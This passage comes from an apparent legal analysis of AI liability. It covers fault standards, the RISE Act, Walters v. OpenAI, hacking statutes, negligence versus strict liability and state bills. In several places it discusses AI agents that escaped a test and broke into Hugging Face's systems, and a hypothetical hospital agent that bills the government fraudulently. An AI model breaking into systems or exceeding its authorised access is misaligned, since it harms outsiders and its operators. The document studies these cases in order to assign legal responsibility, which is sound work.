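U.S. Senator Cynthia Lummis's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* uses a similar fault standard in a more limited setting. It would protect developers when a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, uses AI to serve a client. The professional must hold a licence, owe the client a duty of care and exercise independent judgment. The bill gives professionals no immunity, so a patient could still sue a doctor who relied carelessly on an AI diagnosis.

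The immunity covers a product's "errors", which include false, misleading or incomplete outputs if "a reasonable developer could foresee" that they would cause harm. Errors also include failures to do something the product represents itself as able to do. The first definition is close to a description of negligence, so the bill would excuse many of the mistakes for which developers would otherwise be most likely to pay damages.

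In return, the developer must publish much more than SB 3444 required. Before deployment, it must release a model card describing the product's training data sources, test results, intended uses and protections against errors. It must also release the model specification, meaning the instructions that shape the product's behaviour. These include hidden system prompts, any guiding document used in training and the guidance given to human raters. The developer may redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and must justify each redaction in writing. It must also give professionals clear documentation of the product's known limitations and failures.

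A developer would lose the immunity, or never have it, in these cases:

- It acted recklessly or committed wilful misconduct.
- It did not update its documents within 30 days of deploying a new version or discovering a new and material kind of failure, and this caused a harm after the deadline.
- The claim rests on fraud or knowing misrepresentation.
- The claim concerns conduct outside a professional's use of the product.

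The 30-day rule gives professionals useful information, but its timing favours developers. Suppose a developer learns on 1 March that its product sometimes misses a dangerous drug interaction, and a patient dies on 20 March because the doctor had no warning. The missed-update exception would not apply, because the deadline had not passed. The family would have to show that the developer was reckless in staying silent, which might be possible if the developer understood how serious the failure was.

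The objection that victims go without protection is weaker against the RISE Act than against SB 3444, because a trained person stands between the model and the victim, has access to the developer's warnings and must still take reasonable care. But the immunity covers errors in professional work regardless of who is hurt. If an engineer used AI to check a bridge design and the bridge injured a passer-by, the immunity could block the passer-by's claim against the developer. The bill would override conflicting state law on these claims. Congress had not passed it by 1 December 2025, the effective date in its text.

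### A knowledge standard already in force

American defamation law already limits liability for false statements about public figures to publishers who knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The Supreme Court set this rule for public officials in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), calling the required fault "actual malice", though it does not require spite. The Court later extended the rule to other public figures, and in *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968) it explained that a reckless publisher must have had serious doubts about the truth, so failing to investigate is not enough by itself. The plaintiff must also meet a strict standard of proof, showing actual malice by clear and convincing evidence.

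The Court reasoned that mistakes are inevitable in public debate, and that publishers who had to pay for every careless one would also hold back true statements. The case for protecting AI developers is similar. But in *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) the Court refused to extend the full rule to private people, partly because they have less opportunity to answer a falsehood and have not sought public attention. States may let them recover for actual loss if they prove negligence. A stranger injured by an AI system is much more like a private person than a politician.

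In May 2025, a Georgia trial court applied these rules to a chatbot in *Walters v. OpenAI*. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. ChatGPT invented an accusation that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled money from a gun-rights organisation. Riehl soon established that this was false and did not publish it. Walters sued, and the court ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

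One of the court's grounds did not depend on fault. Riehl had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong and had reason to doubt this answer, so the court held that a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken it as a statement of fact.

The court also held that Walters had not proved fault. He had no evidence that OpenAI took less care than a reasonable company would have, and the court refused to treat releasing an error-prone system as negligent in itself, since that would come close to strict liability. It then held that Walters was a public figure and had not shown actual malice. Nobody at OpenAI knew about the statement, and knowing that ChatGPT sometimes makes mistakes did not mean the company knew this answer was probably false.

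Fault also mattered to part of the ruling on damages. Walters admitted that he had suffered no actual loss. He could not recover presumed damages, which the law sometimes awards without proof of loss, because he had not shown actual malice. He was also ineligible for punitive damages because he had not asked OpenAI for a correction.

Walters would therefore have lost even if negligence had been enough. The case is more useful for showing how a court decides what a company knew. This court looked at what people at OpenAI knew about one particular output, and on that approach a developer will almost never know about a harmful output before the first victim complains. After a complaint, a company that leaves the same falsehood in place can no longer say that it did not know.

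### Whose recklessness counts when an agent breaks in?

Hacking law also requires a guilty state of mind. Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking statute, prosecutors must show that the defendant knew the facts that made its access unauthorised. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Leonard Bailey, former head of the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, would not bring charges under the current statute for break-ins like the one at Hugging Face. Elimu Kajunju, a privacy and cybersecurity lawyer, disagrees. He thinks only the first company whose agents did this could plausibly deny knowing, because everyone else has now seen what such agents can do.

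Kajunju's argument makes recklessness easier to prove, since a company can no longer treat break-ins as a remote possibility. It is weaker as proof of knowledge. The court in *Walters* rejected a similar argument, distinguishing ChatGPT's general tendency to make mistakes from the falsehood of one answer. A developer could likewise say that it knew about the capability but not the particular break-in.

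The hacking statute already contains a recklessness clause. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), a law firm's note to clients, suggests using it against a company that runs a powerful hacking model with its safeguards off and some connection to the internet. However, the clause covers someone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation and then recklessly causes damage. Switching off safeguards may show recklessness about the damage, but the access must still be intentional.

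Cohen and colleagues note that no court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes an intrusion, and the precedents they cite do not settle the question. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-copying program spread further than he expected, but he had written it to enter other people's computers. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), the carmaker itself sent the software update that damaged a customer's car. OpenAI's staff, by contrast, gave their agents a test to solve and did not send them to Hugging Face.

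Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026 to deal with such cases. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, the bill would apply parts of the hacking statute to operators (deployers, in the terms used here) that knowingly run an AI agent that "recklessly causes" hacking damage or loss. Almost every operator knows it is running an agent, so liability would depend mainly on the recklessness requirement.

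The wording refers to recklessness by the agent, while Hawley's own explanation refers to recklessness by people, and the two readings lead to different results. In an article quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, he wrote that users would be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way".

| What happens | If the agent's recklessness counts | If the operator's recklessness counts |
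|---|---|---|
| A well-supervised agent breaks into a hospital's records despite sensible precautions and takes an obvious risk of damaging them | Liable | Not liable |
| The operator ignores warnings that its agent is breaking into other systems, and the agent goes on to damage one in an obviously dangerous way | Liable | Liable |
| The operator ignores the same warnings, and the agent does damage through a step that would have looked safe to a human in its place | Not liable | Liable |

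If the agent's recklessness counts, an operator could be liable no matter how careful it was, much as employers are liable for their employees' wrongs. If the operator's recklessness counts, the bill would not hold merely careless operators liable, much as SB 3444 would not have held careless developers liable.

A court judging the agent would also need a way to decide whether a machine was aware of a risk. It could look for signs of awareness in the agent's written reasoning, but that record may be incomplete or may not reflect what produced the action. The court could instead ask whether a human who did the same thing would have been reckless. The law professor Paul Ohm made a similar comparison at a Senate hearing in September, saying that the reports on the summer's incidents would read like an indictment if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee".

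SB 3444 used the same approach in its test of whether an agent's conduct would be a crime "if committed by a human". This helps, but the court still has to decide what the imaginary human knew. The same use of a password is innocent if the person believes her employer gave it to her for a test, but not if she knows it is stolen.

Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* gives an example in which liability could depend heavily on whose state of mind courts consider. A struggling hospital tells an agent to maximise its income without breaking the law. After some months, the agent starts using false billing codes to overcharge the government. Health care fraud is a crime only if the defendant acts "knowingly and willfully", and no human at the hospital knew about the false codes. A court that considered the agent's reasoning might treat its conclusion that the hospital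 needed more money as a motive, whereas the managers might at worst have been careless in not checking the bills.

The Hawley–Murphy bill treats developers differently from operators. A developer would be civilly and criminally liable if it "knew, or had reason to know" that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place. This is essentially a negligence standard with criminal penalties. Leading developers test their models' hacking abilities, so most would find it hard to deny knowing, and the dispute would be over whether their safeguards were reasonable.

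The bill's standard is also lower than the one Hawley had described days earlier. He had written that corporations would be liable when they designed agents "in a reckless fashion". Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that at the hearing he again spoke of companies that make a product "in a reckless kind of way". A developer that honestly but carelessly overestimated its safeguards would escape liability under Hawley's descriptions but not under the bill.

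### Careless releases that nobody chose to make dangerous

The main objection to a recklessness threshold is that most careless releases are probably neither knowing nor reckless. Nobody has counted them, but large organisations often fail without anyone consciously deciding to take a serious risk. A team may skip a test because it assumes another team has run it, or a warning may never reach the person who approves the release. On OpenAI's account, the Hugging Face breach involved such lapses, which a jury could find careless but not reckless.

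Cohen and colleagues advise their clients that before a company reduces its safeguards, it should record its risk assessment, the containment measures it relies on and who approved the decision, because such a record can defeat a claim of recklessness. A recklessness rule would therefore reward companies for keeping these records, which would probably prevent some bad decisions. But a sincere assessment that was badly wrong could protect a company almost as well as a good one, and a developer that never looked for a danger could not have consciously ignored it.

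Some supporters reply that deployers would still owe reasonable care and would therefore demand safer models. The RISE Act relies on this reasoning, which is plausible for a large hospital with specialist staff. It is less convincing for a small business that has to accept a provider's standard terms, especially when those terms make the customer responsible for the AI's mistakes.

A better reply is that measures other than lawsuits can also make developers careful, and that oversight before release can catch mistakes no one at the company has noticed. Whether it does depends on what the overseer can require. One of Ball's certifiers could refuse to certify the developer in the running example until it bought the $15 million safeguard. Under SB 3444, the same developer could have left the safeguard out of its protocol, followed the protocol and kept its protection from liability.

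## The case for negligence

A negligence rule covers failures that a recklessness rule excuses, such as a skipped test or a warning that never reached the right person. Negligence is also the existing law. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, observes that it is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers. Ramakrishnan notes that most scholars writing about AI liability favour something stricter, but offers a qualified defence of keeping negligence.

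### A general duty for general-purpose models

Ramakrishnan writes about foundation models, which developers train on broad data and then adapt to many uses. The same model can be a chatbot for one customer and an agent that writes software for another. Stricter kinds of liability developed for narrower things, such as explosives or retail goods, and they leave gaps when applied to a foundation model. Product liability, for example, depends on a sale or distribution. It would not cover a developer that let a thief copy its model's weights, or one that lost control of a model it used only in-house, but the duty to take reasonable care covers both.

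Ramakrishnan's second argument concerns benefits that a developer cannot charge for. Suppose a model teaches programming so well that a novice learns enough to break into a stranger's crypto wallet. He thinks virtually no court would make the developer pay merely because the model taught the novice those skills. Or suppose users ask a model about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. If the developer had to pay whenever someone used the answer to harm himself, it would train the model to refuse far too often, which would hurt everyone else who asked. Under negligence, the developer pays only if giving the answer was unjustified.

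This argument has less force when an agent attacks a stranger on its own initiative, because no user loses a useful answer if the developer prevents the attack. Even then, a developer that had to pay for every such attack might be slower to offer agents.

Ramakrishnan also considers how the fault standard affects lawyers' influence inside a company. Under negligence, a general counsel can tell the leadership that following the industry's best safety practices will help in court. That argument fails under strict liability, and Ramakrishnan fears that lawyers would then have less influence than programmers and business managers, who may worry less about the risk. This concern applies to accidents large enough to bankrupt the company. For smaller ones, a lawyer could still argue that preventing accidents reduces what the company pays in damages.

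### Two changes to negligence law

Ramakrishnan thinks negligence law is inadequate as it stands. It rarely covers purely financial loss, such as when a developer's AI sales agent defrauds a customer, or emotional harm, such as when a chatbot draws a child into sexual conversation. In either case, the developer may owe nothing, however careless it was. Ramakrishnan compares such a developer to a famous stock trader whose trained parrot escapes and starts giving market tips. The trader owes nothing to people who lose money by following the tips, and existing doctrine does not distinguish him from the developer.

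Ramakrishnan's first proposal is a duty to take care not to release agents that do what would be a crime or an intentional tort if a human did it. He keeps the duty specific because a general duty to avoid causing emotional distress would cover too much. For example, it might make OpenAI liable to users who had become attached to GPT-4o and grieved when the company withdrew it. He finds some support in *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), in which New York's highest court let victims of a fraud sue an investment bank for negligently supervising the employee who defrauded them. Their loss was purely financial, but the bank knew or should have known that this employee was a particular risk. Ramakrishnan argues that a developer is even closer to the wrongdoing than the bank was, because the developer made the agent.

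The proposal could help a company in Hugging Face's position. Ramakrishnan notes that tort law offers no remedy when a model repeatedly enters a database without damaging it, even if the owner spends heavily on investigating. A court could fill this gap by using the federal hacking statute to define what the agent must not do, and asking whether the developer took reasonable care to prevent it. The victim would not have to prove that anyone at the developer knew about the break-in.

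The second proposal makes carelessness easier to prove, mainly to spare victims the cost of proving it. If a model plainly malfunctions, for instance by encouraging a user to kill himself, Ramakrishnan would let the jury find negligence without further evidence of what the developer did wrong. Courts already allow a similar inference under *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself") when an accident is of a kind that ordinarily results from negligence. A stronger version would require the developer to prove that it had been careful.

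A malfunction might mean behaviour that would be seriously unlawful if a human did it, that violates clear public expectations of safety, or that contradicts the developer's intentions for the model. A plausible but mistaken diagnosis would not count as a malfunction. The intentions test could penalise developers that publish detailed rules for their models, since victims could cite any rule the model broke. Ramakrishnan partly avoids this problem by also counting intentions that a careful developer would have had.

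### Releasing before the tests are finished

In one of the lawsuits over OpenAI's release of GPT-4o, the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, allege that the chatbot encouraged him. They also allege that OpenAI moved the model's launch to 13 May 2024 to beat Google by a day, squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week and overruled staff who wanted more time. OpenAI says that it tested the model thoroughly, including for risks to users' mental health, and that the model passed.

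Suppose another developer plans eight weeks of testing but releases its model after four because a rival is about to launch. A criminal then uses the model to injure someone. The developer will argue that the criminal is responsible. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts now tend to accept this argument only if the misuse was unforeseeable, which is difficult for a company to claim if it has publicly warned of that misuse. But judges can also rule that the developer had no duty to prevent the misuse, just as they have ruled that car dealers need not check whether their customers have driving licences. States have disagreed about whether gun makers must guard against misuse, and they may disagree about AI developers too.

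Courts also consider industry custom. If comparable developers finish such tests before release, stopping halfway is strong evidence of negligence. If they all stop early, the developer has a better defense but can still be found negligent. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Hand held that the tugs should have carried working radios to receive storm warnings, even though the industry had not generally adopted them.

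Violating a safety statute can be strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence if the statute is meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. If the developer committed to eight weeks of testing in its framework, releasing after four would violate the framework and probably the statute. A court might still give the violation little weight in a case about one death, because the statute is meant for much larger disasters. Courts generally treat a company's departure from its own policies as relevant but not conclusive, partly to avoid punishing companies that set themselves high standards.

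Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose using an AI system's safety architecture as a proxy for the standard of care. The architecture could provide evidence when a company's records are sparse, but it may not reveal that the developer cut a test short.

The court could then compare the cost of waiting with the harm that waiting would have prevented, as Hand did in *Carroll Towing*. The figures below are again assumptions, in millions of dollars.

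| Weeks of testing | Cost of testing and delay | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 30 | 38 |
| 6 | 12 | 19 | 31 |
| 8 | 16 | 14 | 30 |
| 10 | 20 | 11 | 31 |

The developer is negligent if it releases after four weeks instead of eight, because it saves $8 million but adds $16 million of expected harm. Reasonable care does not require it to wait two more weeks after the eighth, because that would cost $4 million and prevent only $3 million of harm.

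When a developer delays a release and a rival launches first, much of what the developer loses goes to the rival, and customers still get a product. The delay hurts the company but mostly not society, so a jury should give little weight to the wish to launch a day before a competitor. Society loses more from delay when the model offers something nobody else can, such as a better way to detect a disease.

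The victim must also show that the missing weeks of testing caused her injury. She can barely do so here, because finishing the tests would have prevented 16 in every 30 accidents, just over half. If the developer had stopped after six weeks, it would still have been negligent, because the last two weeks of testing would have cost $4 million and prevented $5 million of harm. But those two weeks would have prevented only 5 in every 19 accidents, so she could lose on causation, as with the partial safeguards discussed earlier.

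Weil has argued that having to link missing tests to a particular injury is a reason to prefer strict liability. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax this requirement when the negligence is clear. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a case about a drug overdose, a federal appeals court said that if conduct is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury could find that the conduct caused it. Under that approach, the victim of the six-week release could still win. Ramakrishnan accepts that other courts may be less generous to victims.

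### Can the release itself be negligent?

A court can decide whether a developer should have tested a model for another four weeks without deciding whether it should have built the model. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) expects courts to ask whether AI developers used well-established safety techniques. He doubts they will ask whether it was reasonable to build a certain kind of system, given how little anyone knows about making it safe. He expects them to treat AI as they treat driving, where they judge how someone drove but not whether the trip was worth the risk.

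In a 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil adds that some harmful behaviour may emerge in ways that current science cannot predict or prevent. In such cases, a court could find no reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take.

Ramakrishnan answers that the developer could have chosen not to release the model. Economists might call this a choice about activity level, but he thinks it is at least as natural to call it a lack of care in releasing models. Juries receive broad instructions about what a reasonably careful person would have done, and these do not separate activity level from care. He also cites courts that have treated the decision to go ahead with an activity as a possible breach. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a drug company violates its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone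 to use. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), an English case about a woman hit by a cricket ball, Lord Reid said that people should not play cricket at all on a ground where the game creates a substantial risk.

These precedents support Ramakrishnan only up to a point. A drug that is too harmful for anyone has no proper use, whereas a general-purpose model may have millions of satisfied users, whose benefits a jury would have to weigh against the harm. The woman in *Bolton* lost because the risk was so small. Ramakrishnan also acknowledges that judges sometimes refuse to let juries decide whether merely making a product was negligent. He thinks they are unlikely to refuse in AI cases, because society accepts the ordinary risks of driving but does not accept a company's inability to make a dangerous system safe as an excuse for releasing it. He says a developer that used this defence would invite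 punitive damages.

He found no case in which an AI developer had tried it. In the cases he found, developers said they had taken reasonable precautions. This is consistent with his view that the other defence would fail, but equally consistent with Weil's prediction that courts will focus on precautions.

Weil's objection therefore seems weak when the dispute is about releasing a model too early, and stronger when even a well-tested model would do more harm than good. On Ramakrishnan's view, a jury could find such a release negligent, but Shavell's doubt that courts can make that judgment well still applies.

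### When nobody knows how much care is enough

The developer in the testing example could work out that eight weeks was the right amount, but a real developer cannot be sure what a jury will require. Richard Craswell and John Calfee found in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986) that this uncertainty affects a company's incentives in two opposing ways. It gives the company a reason to add the margin of safety described earlier. But a careless company may also escape liability, so it does not expect to pay for all the harm it causes and has a reason to take less care. Companies tend to take too much care when the uncertainty is narrow and too little when it is wide.

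Suppose every victim sues and a developer found negligent pays for all the harm. With narrow uncertainty, the chance of a negligence finding is 100 per cent after four weeks of testing, 90 per cent after six, 50 per cent after eight and 10 per cent after ten. With wide uncertainty, the chances for the same testing periods are 60, 55, 50 and 45 per cent. The table shows the developer's expected total cost of testing, delay and damages, in millions of dollars.

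| Weeks of testing | Narrow uncertainty | Wide uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 38.0 | 26.0 |
| 6 | 29.1 | 22.5 |
| 8 | 23.0 | 23.0 |
| 10 | 21.1 | 25.0 |

The developer tests for ten weeks when uncertainty is narrow, two weeks longer than is worthwhile. When uncertainty is wide, it stops after six weeks, because another two would cost $4 million and reduce its expected damages by only about $3.5 million.

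AI developers are probably closer to the case of wide uncertainty, because they have so few customs and court decisions to guide them. If jurors' hindsight bias made a negligence finding 20 percentage points more likely at every length of testing, the developer facing wide uncertainty would test for the full eight weeks. The bias would help by making negligence work more like strict liability, and developers would find it as unfair as strict liability.

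Legislatures can also reduce the uncertainty by describing what reasonable care involves. California nearly did so with SB 1047, a 2024 bill covering models that cost more than $100 million to train. Earlier versions required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" that their models would not pose an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a disaster. Amendments in August replaced this with a duty to take reasonable care, a standard closer to existing negligence law. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, objecting that it singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them in high-risk settings.

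SB 1047 would have let the state's attorney general, rather than victims, sue for violations. Courts would have had to consider the quality of the developer's safety protocol, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. None of these factors would have been conclusive. Developers would have known from the list what evidence to have ready, though not how many weeks to test. The bill also went further than Illinois' SB 3444 by making the quality of the protocol matter.

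### Filling the gap until regulation arrives

Van der Merwe and colleagues, including Ramakrishnan, wrote in 2024 that they would probably choose regulation over tort law for the most advanced AI if they had to pick one. They wanted tort law to fill the gap until regulation arrived and to support it afterwards. Courts can judge a new practice before a regulator has written a rule about it, and companies may find it harder to influence courts in many states than to influence a single agency.

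Complying with regulations is normally evidence of care but does not rule out liability, so developers still have a reason to do more than the rules require. Van der Merwe and colleagues are cautious about safe harbours because a developer that is protected once it meets a fixed standard has less reason to improve on it, and AI safety methods are still immature.

Tort law is slow to establish what care AI developers should take. A case can take years or decades, and most end in a settlement before any court explains what care the defendant should have taken. Developers replace their leading models within months, so a judgment will usually concern a model that is long out of date. Van der Merwe and colleagues also warn that the deterrent effect of liability depends on each company's own estimate of the danger, so the companies that most underestimate it may release the most.

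Some regulation has arrived since 2024, including SB 53 and the Illinois audit law, but Ramakrishnan still calls American oversight of foundation models "anemic". In a 2024 *Wall Street Journal* article, "Tort Law Is the Best Way to Regulate AI", he suggested that direct safety regulation might be premature. He now thinks that highly dangerous capabilities are emerging, and that officials or independent experts need legal power to check developers' work before anyone is hurt. Fear of lawsuits can discourage a company from investigating its own risks, and damages cannot fully deter harms larger than the company could pay for.

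He also suggests ways for legislatures to strengthen liability after a catastrophe. One is to impose extra damages on a developer, and personal liability on its directors, if the developer omitted a specific precaution that a comparable developer used and the omission plausibly led to the disaster. This would give companies a much clearer minimum than "reasonable care". It would also let the most cautious developer set that minimum for its competitors, even where a precaution cost more than the harm it prevented.

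## The case for strict liability

Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm its system causes, so courts do not have to decide how much care is enough. The developer decides which precautions are worth their cost. Gabriel Weil makes the fullest argument for applying this rule to frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models). He doubts that negligence suits can reach a developer's most important decisions.

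### Weil's argument

Weil starts with people who never agreed to the risk and who, unlike users, cannot pressure a developer by switching to a competitor. Without lawsuits, the developer and its customers get the system's benefits while these people bear part of the harm.

The textbook remedy is to make whoever creates such a cost pay it. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) considers doing this with a tax. A tax suits carbon emissions because economists can estimate the damage done by a tonne of carbon dioxide. Nobody can estimate the risk a particular model adds with similar confidence, so a government would struggle to set the rate. But when a model hurts someone, the victim can often trace the injury to it, and a court can order the developer to pay for the actual loss.

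Negligence suits also make developers pay for injuries, but Weil expects courts to ask only whether the developer took familiar precautions. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he imagines a developer that does all the standard training and testing before releasing a model. Someone then gets around the safeguards and uses the model to run a massive internet scam. Weil thinks the developer would probably escape liability, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold. This seems too pessimistic, since a jury that read the engineers' emails might well find the release careless. But Weil is right that nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe, so a developer can follow every best practice and still release something dangerous.

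A developer that pays for all harm has to consider choices that Weil thinks a court would not examine, such as whether to build a certain kind of system at all, or whether to wait six months for better tools to understand how it works. Weil told Filan (2024), in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, that the main advantage of strict liability is that the government does not need to know which steps would make a model safe. Developers have most of the expertise, and strict liability gives them a reason to look for precautions that no regulator has thought of. Legislators also do not have to agree on how dangerous AI is, because a developer whose models cause no harm pays nothing.

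Because developers may underestimate the danger, Weil would require them to carry insurance, so that they have to convince an insurer as well as themselves that the risk is acceptable. He would add punitive damages to cover the risk of disasters too large for any company to pay for.

He accepts that some harms would escape liability. If a company publishes a model's weights and terrorists build a weapon with a modified copy, a court could plausibly make the company pay. But a court could not make the first company pay if the publication helps rivals catch up and the pressure leads another company to rush out something harmful.

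Weil also expects developers to spend too little on safety research, because competitors share the benefits. If four similar rivals could also use the research in the earlier example, it would prevent $40 million of harm instead of $8 million. But no developer would pay more than the $4.8 million it would save in damages, unless it could charge the others.

### Abnormally dangerous activities

The strict liability that courts already apply to a few dangerous activities goes back to the English case *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868). John Rylands, a mill owner, hired contractors to build a reservoir. They found old mine shafts under the site and did not seal them properly. When the reservoir filled, water burst through the shafts and flooded Thomas Fletcher's coal mine. Rylands himself had not been careless, but the House of Lords held him liable because he had collected something on his land that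 was likely to do damage if it escaped, and because this was what Lord Cairns called a "non-natural use" of the land.

The American version covers "abnormally dangerous" activities, of which blasting is the standard example. Courts often take their tests from the Restatements of Torts, influential summaries of the case law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. A judge decides whether an activity qualifies, not a jury. The Second Restatement (1977) lists six factors:

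- how high the risk of some harm to people or property is
- how likely it is that the harm will be great
- whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk
- how common the activity is
- whether the place is suitable for it
- whether its dangers outweigh its value to the community

A court weighs these factors together, and an activity can qualify without meeting them all. Under the Third Restatement (2010), an activity must meet both of two requirements. It must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use.

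Of the Second Restatement's factors for deciding whether an activity is abnormally dangerous, and so subject to strict liability, frontier AI best fits the severity of the potential harm. Even a slight chance of harm can be enough if the harm would be as great as that of a nuclear explosion, and supporters of strict liability worry about models that could help make a bioweapon or shut down a power grid.

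The degree of risk is more disputed. Cecil Abungu, who criticised strict liability in a co-written essay for the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that dynamite and wild animals had already hurt people, and that experts and the public agree they are dangerous. AI had not yet caused a catastrophe, and experts disagreed about whether it would. The break-ins of 2026 weaken this argument slightly, since they showed that agents can escape from a test and attack outsiders. But they caused no known physical harm, the kind of harm the Third Restatement's test concerns.

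Whether care can eliminate the risk depends on the accident. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), Richard Posner, by then a federal judge, refused to apply strict liability to a manufacturer whose toxic chemical had leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago, because care could have prevented the leak and negligence law could therefore deal with it. A developer could make the same argument about the Hugging Face breach, which working monitoring might have stopped, but not easily about harmful behaviour that no known test would have revealed. Ramakrishnan's view that a careful developer would not release a model with such behaviour counts against strict liability here, because it implies that reasonable care can always remove the risk.

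Whether the location is suitable hardly matters for a model that can do damage anywhere. The activity's value to the community favours the developer, but the Third Restatement dropped that factor.

Common use is the hardest test to meet, because so many people use AI at home and at work. Weil replies that the relevant activity is training and deploying frontier models, which requires enormous computing power. The Second Restatement's commentary supports him, since its test is whether many people in the community carry on the activity themselves. But the Third Restatement's commentary treats supplying electricity and gas as common, even if only one company does it, because the wires and pipes reach most buildings. In this respect, chatbots are more like electricity than dynamite. Ramakrishnan adds that even models with highly dangerous capabilities will become less unusual as more developers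 catch up.

A judge could avoid the problem of common usage by defining the activity narrowly. *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* (Henson, 2024) argues that AI can qualify as abnormally dangerous, and applies the six factors for that classification to one use, a health-management tool. For a frontier developer, a comparably narrow definition might be testing hacking agents with reduced safeguards, which is not a common activity.

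Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities is also harder to apply to a release than to the Hugging Face breach, because a released model is no longer under its maker's control. In *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985), for example, Oregon's Supreme Court refused to apply the doctrine to the marketing of handguns because the danger came from their misuse.

Abungu wrote that even Weil thought advanced AI very unlikely to meet the legal definition of an abnormally dangerous activity. Weil objected that this was not his view. He believes that courts persuaded of the most extreme risks should treat training and deploying advanced AI as abnormally dangerous, but he concedes that this would be "a substantial doctrinal innovation" and that a mechanical application of existing law would not produce it. On either view, a developer planning a release has little reason to expect strict liability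 of this kind unless a legislature imposes it.

### The Future of Life Institute's bill

In July 2026 a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI published a model bill for states to adopt. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* declares that developing, training and releasing a frontier model is abnormally dangerous, so courts would not have to work through the factors. A frontier developer would be strictly liable for catastrophic harm, defined as any of the following:

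- the death of at least 100 people
- substantial injury or illness of at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or of anything else whose disruption would be debilitating for the state
- more than $1 billion of property damage within twelve months

These thresholds resemble those in Illinois' SB 3444, which would have excused a merely careless developer once the harm was large enough. This bill would instead make even a careful developer pay for harm above its thresholds. Below them, ordinary law would continue to apply. The $1 billion accident in the running example would fall just short, because the damage has to exceed that amount.

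Deaths and injuries count whether they come from one event or build up over twelve months across all of a developer's models. The bill could therefore cover separate incidents, such as suicides. But a family relying on the cumulative count would have to show that the developer's models had caused at least 99 other deaths within a year.

The bill covers a company only if it has carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations and develops or controls a frontier model. The bill leaves the number of operations in brackets for each state to settle, and defines a frontier model by what it can do. The bill's text applies the computing threshold to the company, although the Future of Life Institute's summary of the bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), describes it as applying to the model. A developer that had crossed the threshold once could be liable for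 its smaller models too, while one that had never crossed it would be exempt however dangerous its model was.

Liability is joint and several, so victims can collect the full amount from any responsible developer. Suppose one frontier developer trains a model, a second fine-tunes it, and a start-up builds it into an app that causes $2 billion of damage. The victims could collect all $2 billion from the first developer. If a court held the second responsible for 40 per cent, the first could recover $800 million from it, but would have to cover that share itself if the second had gone bankrupt. The start-up would owe nothing under the bill, though victims could still sue it for negligence. Under this rule, victims don't have to work out who contributed what, and developers have a reason to be careful about who modifies their models.

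Under the bill, a developer that publishes a model's weights would be liable for catastrophic harm from any use or modified version of the model within five years, if the harm was reasonably foreseeable. The bill's general rule has no time limit and does not require foreseeability. Read strictly, the bill could therefore treat published weights more leniently than a model the developer can still switch off, which is presumably not what the institute wants.

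The bill also overrides contract terms that require arbitration, limit liability or choose the court in advance, and it voids clauses that make customers reimburse a frontier developer for what it owes under the bill. The institute argues that developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller companies that have little ability to test or fix the model. The ban on arbitration terms would probably not survive, because federal law overrides state rules that single out arbitration agreements. In *Marmet Health Care Center v. Brown* (2012), the Supreme Court applied this principle to wrongful-death claims against nursing homes. Third parties would be unaffected because they never agreed to arbitrate.

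### Two bills for smaller harms

New Jersey's A5607, introduced on 5 October 2026, sets no minimum level of harm for liability. According to Legal 500's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots As Products* (2026), a chatbot provider would be liable for any injury a user suffers from using its chatbot, even if the provider had taken all reasonable care and had no contract with the user. One Assembly committee approved the bill on 19 October, and in November it was before another.

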